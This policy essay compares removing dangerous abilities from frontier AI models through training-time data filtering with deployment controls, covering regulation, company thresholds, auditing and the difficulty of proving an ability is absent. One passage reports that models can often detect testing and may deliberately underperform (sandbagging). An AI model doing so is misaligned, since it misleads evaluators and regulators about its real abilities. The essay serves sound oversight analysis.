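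Other parts of the order assume that the dangerous cyber ability will exist and that defenders should have it. The order directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer that removed the cyber ability from its model would avoid the designation, but the model would be less useful to those hospitals and banks.

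States have done more to make duties binding. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws regulating frontier models, and that a bipartisan federal draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must explain in the framework how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations they apply, and how they review those mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. Developers choose the thresholds and mitigations themselves, so they largely decide whether to restrict an ability in training or at deployment.

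### Company thresholds

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum typically first test whether a model has an ability that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, they add mitigations and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

Removing the ability could therefore count as compliance in two ways. A model that never learned the dangerous material may stay below the threshold, in which case the company doesn't have to add further safeguards. If a model has already crossed the threshold, removal can count as a mitigation, provided the company can show that the ability is gone.

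OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on deployment controls once a model crossed a threshold, and neither company's 2025 safety policy required it to remove an ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, it kept the cyber skill in the model and restricted who could use it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights once a model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

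OpenAI restricted its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in training by filtering the data, and released the model after judging that it had not reached the High capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Thresholds based on ability give companies a reason to invest in training-time restrictions, because staying below the threshold saves the cost of classifiers, vetting and monitoring. They also give companies a reason to test less rigorously, because an ability that the tests miss doesn't count toward the threshold.

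### How developers and scientists rate data filtering

Frontier Model Forum sorts mitigations into five classes:

- limiting what the model can do, for example by data filtering or unlearning
- training it to behave well, including by refusing requests
- detecting harmful use and intervening
- controlling who has access
- helping governments and others defend themselves

Only methods in the first class are meant to leave a model without an ability. This class also includes distilling a large model into a specialised one, which might be good at medical diagnosis but lack weapons knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear how well this would stop anyone from reconstructing the missing ability.

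The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers rely more on measures applied after deployment because they can implement and assess these more reliably. This reason is independent of the common-cause argument, since a developer might struggle to show that a filter had removed a dangerous ability even if it had done so without weakening the useful ones.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more favorable to filtering. It calls filtering an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge and the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report also describes filtering as promising. Part of the disagreement with industry comes from the kind of model each side has in mind, since a company that sells access from its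 own servers has less need for a safeguard that still works after the model's weights are published.

The Singapore group's recommendations differ by field. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues recommend work on shared data filters and on unlearning that resists retraining. Their priorities for cyber misuse include harder tests, faster patching and better monitoring. Filtering is not among those priorities, although they mention elsewhere that it can limit knowledge of cyberattacks. This difference fits the experiments so far, which have removed facts about biology more convincingly than coding skill.

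The consensus proposes that companies share filters, because this is easy to do and no developer benefits from having, for example, bioweapon protocols in its data. That argument is convincing for material with almost no legitimate use, but companies would find it much harder to agree on a shared filter for general virology. The consensus also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which abilities filtering works for, or how to do it well at scale. It is not a policy document, so it doesn't require anyone to filter.

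### Proving that an ability is absent

A regulator can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose testers ask a model for a working exploit 300 times and never get one. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail all 300 times about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one working exploit.

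Even this assumes that the testers are as skilled as the attacker and that the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can now often tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. A model might deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging.

Under the EU Code's more limited standard, signatories must try to prevent sandbagging, and their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. Their methods may include fine-tuning. A regulator could turn this into a test with a set budget, such as whether $10,000 of retraining restores a restricted ability. The filtered protein models would fail easily. The Deep Ignorance text models would be harder to judge, because the budget would also have to cover finding suitable text for retraining.

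A regulator could also inspect the training data. The Code requires companies to describe their data to the AI Office in general terms and to give evaluators relevant data where appropriate. An inspector could find that a filter missed thousands of documents, but a clean dataset would not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a model may infer some of what the filter removed. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand how the contents of training data relate to the abilities that emerge.

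The AI Office has limited resources for such work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 companies is right, that is about two to seven people per company. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself.

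### Auditing controls that can change

Deployment controls are easier to check. An auditor can send a classifier thousands of harmful and harmless requests, count its errors, and review the records of who received access. Under the Code, a company must generally let independent evaluators test the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. Together, the tests and the report show how much the company relies on its deployment controls.

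This kind of audit can go out of date quickly. Since launching Fable 5, Anthropic has tightened its cyber safeguards and relaxed its biology ones. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company could loosen a safeguard just as quickly to win customers.

The Code partly covers this. If a deliberate change to a model seriously weakens a company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models every six months. But the company judges whether a change is serious enough, and it can skip the six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have stayed the same. On a narrow reading, a company that only relaxed an external classifier might not have to report the change.

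Hardware could eventually make such changes easier to detect. Bengio and colleagues describe trusted chips that could certify who is running what, where and on what scale, without revealing the developer's secrets. A regulator might use these chips to check that a company is still running the model and classifier that auditors tested. The chips could not show whether the model lacks an ability, and developers would still have to make the technology efficient and build it into their data centres.

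A company can also replace the weights on its own servers, so a regulator needs to check a restriction made in training again with each new version. Open-weight models are easier to check because the regulator can download the same file as everyone else, and the developer cannot alter the copies people already have.
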